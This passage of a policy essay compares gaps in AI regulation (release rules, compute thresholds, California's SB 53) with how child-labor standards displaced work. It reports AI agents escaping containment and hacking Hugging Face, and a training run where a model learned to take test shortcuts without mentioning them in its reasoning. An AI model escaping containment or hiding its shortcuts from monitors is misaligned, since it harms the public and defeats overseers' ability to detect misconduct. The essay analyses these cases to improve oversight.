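Most of the US government's known controls on AI models apply when a company wants to release one. On 2 June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading developer, withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from the public. Two weeks later, at the government's request, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing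 System* argues that OpenAI must have taken note of what happened to Anthropic. If so, OpenAI responded to a threat, as the garment exporters had.

The government has not published the framework. Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. They therefore can't tell whether the government examines a model while only its developer is using it.

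Developers use AI heavily in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks, were speeding up the company's research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the study's estimate that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

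A company's strongest models may also go unreleased for months. In December 2026, Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the chart, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A rule triggered only by release would not yet require anyone to examine the November model.

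California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, partly fills this gap. It requires large developers to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to a copy of the bill from the law firm Sidley. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public can't read them. The law also counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

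Serious AI incidents can fall below a law's reporting threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the threshold for reporting under SB 53, the California law.

A release rule that doesn't cover internal use mostly leaves a gap in coverage, because developers have to use a model internally before they can release it, whatever the law says. The rule causes displacement only if it leads developers to keep models internal for longer, or to do internally what they would otherwise have done in public. This may have happened briefly with GPT-5.6, since 12 days passed between its limited launch on 26 June and the news that the government had approved a broad one. But the delay also kept the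 model away from people who might have misused it, which was presumably its purpose. A release rule can reduce misuse by the public while doing little about the risks of internal use.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Other rules depend on compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. According to National Law Review, SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, one tenth as high, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

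A compute threshold works much like a minimum working age. Officials can apply it without judging how dangerous a particular model is, just as an inspector can apply an age limit without judging whether folding shirts harms a particular girl. Because the threshold doesn't measure danger directly, it sometimes misclassifies models.

It may now do so fairly often. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. California's law counts those stages too, so the comparison is fair.

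A reply to the post pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations. If any did, SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company. But some of the law's duties, such as publishing a transparency report at release, apply to individual models. A Claude model that used 5 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from that duty in California, even though it would exceed the European threshold. SB 53 would not cover a new company that had trained only models of that size, however capable the models were.

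Better training methods make the problem worse every year. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds a year. A model that takes 9 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 3 × 10^26 next year and 10^26 the year after. At that point it would be just as dangerous but would no longer exceed California's threshold.

None of this requires anyone to evade the law. Tech Policy Press, which calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", distinguishes between developers deliberately keeping training runs under a threshold and the threshold eroding as training becomes more efficient. Compute is expensive, so Anthropic had a good reason to train cheaply with or without SB 53. A cluster of training runs at 9 × 10^25 operations that appeared only after the law passed might be evidence of evasion. Edmonds and Shrestha similarly checked whether the share of children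 at work jumped at the legal working age.

Voluntary limits could have the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but warned that this measure has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while making its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. If the limit caused the company to shift its effort to that stage, it would have displaced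 the work within a single company.

### Penalties for what a model writes down

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. One sign is a plan to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without doing the task properly. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

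Counting only the open discussions would have overstated the improvement. Training reinforces any behavior that avoids a penalty, and in this run the model could avoid it by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The model could learn the second behavior without intending to hide anything.

This example is the strongest evidence of the pattern because, unlike those of release rules and compute thresholds, it includes figures for the hidden conduct before and after the penalty. It is also the closest to concealment, as when the girls hid while foreign buyers toured a factory. But it was an accident in one training run at one company, and the penalty was part of training rather than a law. It suggests how a badly designed standard could go wrong. If regulators or customers judged companies by how often their models' reasoning mentioned misconduct,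 companies would have a reason to train the models not to mention it. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

### Gaps, evasion and relocation

The table separates what each example shows from what it might seem to show.

| Rule or penalty | Visible sign | What it can miss | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on release | A public launch | A developer's own use of a model | Mostly a possible gap in coverage, and one short delay |
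| Compute thresholds | Operations used in training | Capable models trained with less compute | A gap that grows as training becomes more efficient |
| Google's accidental penalty | Shortcuts mentioned in written reasoning | Shortcuts the model doesn't mention | Concealment, but not intent |

Extending a rule may be enough to close a gap, but companies that are evading the rule will probably look for a way around the extended version too, so the regulator also needs audits and penalties. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than 0.2 percent of a year's sales, so the damage to its reputation may matter more.

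None of these examples shows that AI rules have moved development to another company or country. The White House framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a consultant who said the framework was never the right tool for China's advanced open models. But Chinese companies were building such models before the framework existed. To show displacement, researchers would need to find developers that moved their training runs after a rule took effect, or customers who switched to a model the rule didn't cover because of the rule.

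Data labeling is the work of tagging examples and grading answers that developers use to train models. A labor standard for a developer's direct contractors could also push this work down to subcontractors, as happened with some soccer ball production in Sialkot. This is reasonable to watch for, but the possibility alone is not evidence that it has happened.

### Where the comparison breaks down

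Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, are much easier to find than garment workshops. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, with a few other companies in the United States and China behind them. Inspectors in Bangladesh had little time for each registered factory and did not visit unregistered workshops. A regulator could plausibly keep full-time inspectors at each leading AI company.

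These companies also need large data centers, which are hard to hide. If a chip can sustain 400 trillion operations a second, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. But a model that needs a tenth as many operations takes only about 2,900. The forum post on Anthropic's figures raises the concern that plans for international agreements rely on monitoring big clusters of chips, and that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

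Inspectors could also have better records for AI than for child labor. Factories in Dhaka often kept no list of the children they dismissed, while an AI company's computers can log which jobs ran, for how long and on which chips. These logs would give inspectors something to check, although a company could still falsify or withhold them.

The poorest families in Basu's models make up for lost income by having their children do more of the forbidden work. An AI company that loses income from a forbidden activity may lay people off or complain to Congress, but it doesn't need to make up the loss by doing more of that activity. No poor household depends on training a frontier model, though data labelers are a partial exception. If a standard led developers to drop a contractor rather than improve its conditions, workers who needed the wages could lose them, as the garment workers did.

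The children who moved to worse jobs suffered the consequences themselves, and researchers could in principle find and interview them. A dangerous AI model that stays out of view may instead harm members of the public who have never heard of it. That makes the harm from displacement harder to trace and possibly much greater.

Some people subject to AI rules want more of them, whereas Bangladesh's garment exporters began by denying that they employed children. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, September 2026) reported that Pachocki had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Still, supporting rules in general is easier than accepting one that delays your own product, and a company may prefer rules that burden its competitors more.

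### The case for partial standards

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, mainly argues that a law that misses some dangerous models can still be worth having if it helps regulators learn what they are missing. Governments that regulate early may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 tries to avoid both problems by making companies disclose how they manage risks and giving officials ways to verify what they say. The report's argument is limited but sound, even though one of its 13 authors has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the companies' reports.

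People who usually distrust regulation have reached similar conclusions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also supports the law's reporting requirements as a source of information for later laws, but says the definition of a frontier model needs work.

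Under the Harkin Bill, officials would have learned which industries used child labor, but not where the children went after leaving them. SB 53 is better designed in this respect because it requires reporting on internal use, which the public can't see.

A weak law can take the place of a stronger one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. Pho reported that after the Hugging Face hack, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the broader bill, considered the veto a mistake. Doepke and Zilibotti made a related argument about child labor, that standards for exports alone could weaken support for a general ban. The early signs in AI are more encouraging. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and in November 2026 *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next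 steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight. But the law is only a year old, and the announcement doesn't guarantee enforcement.

### Remedies that carry over

The most direct remedy is wider coverage. Tech Policy Press recommends using a compute threshold only as an initial screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for important changes after training, and incident reports. The rules could then cover a model because of its capabilities, even if training it took little compute.

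Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing and disclose how they divide it, rather than reporting only single training runs. In their example, research to make models more capable falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent during an agreed slowdown. This resembles checking a stitching center's output against its number of registered stitchers, since the log should account for all the work the chips do. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, which would be accurate enough to detect the drop in their example.

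Inspectors inside AI companies could examine what public rules miss. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. It also proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it uses its compute.

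An earlier assessment shows the limits of such an arrangement. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. This is a much better check than a buyer's tour of a garment factory, because METR saw the evidence and could disclose that some was missing from the published version. But readers can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions. A government inspector with the right to see the full version would help, even if that version stayed confidential.

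Regulators should also check for displacement, starting before they announce a rule. They could fairly easily adapt UNICEF's idea of a child-impact assessment by asking where the forbidden work would go and who would notice. After announcing the rule, they could track how far each company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one, and how many capable models fall just below a regulatory threshold. A sharp rise in either number would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of evasion.

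California already requires a yearly review of which developers and models its law covers. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* directs the state to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. These aims are sensible but favor measures such as compute over tests of what a model can do. The review would be more useful if the state also had to report which dangerous models the current definition had missed.

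People inside a company need to be able to report what inspectors can't see. In Sialkot, adult stitchers explained how employers got around the monitors. California's law forbids retaliation against employees or contractors who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. The people most likely to notice that risky work has moved may include contractors and engineers with no formal safety role, so a law meant to detect such moves should protect them too.
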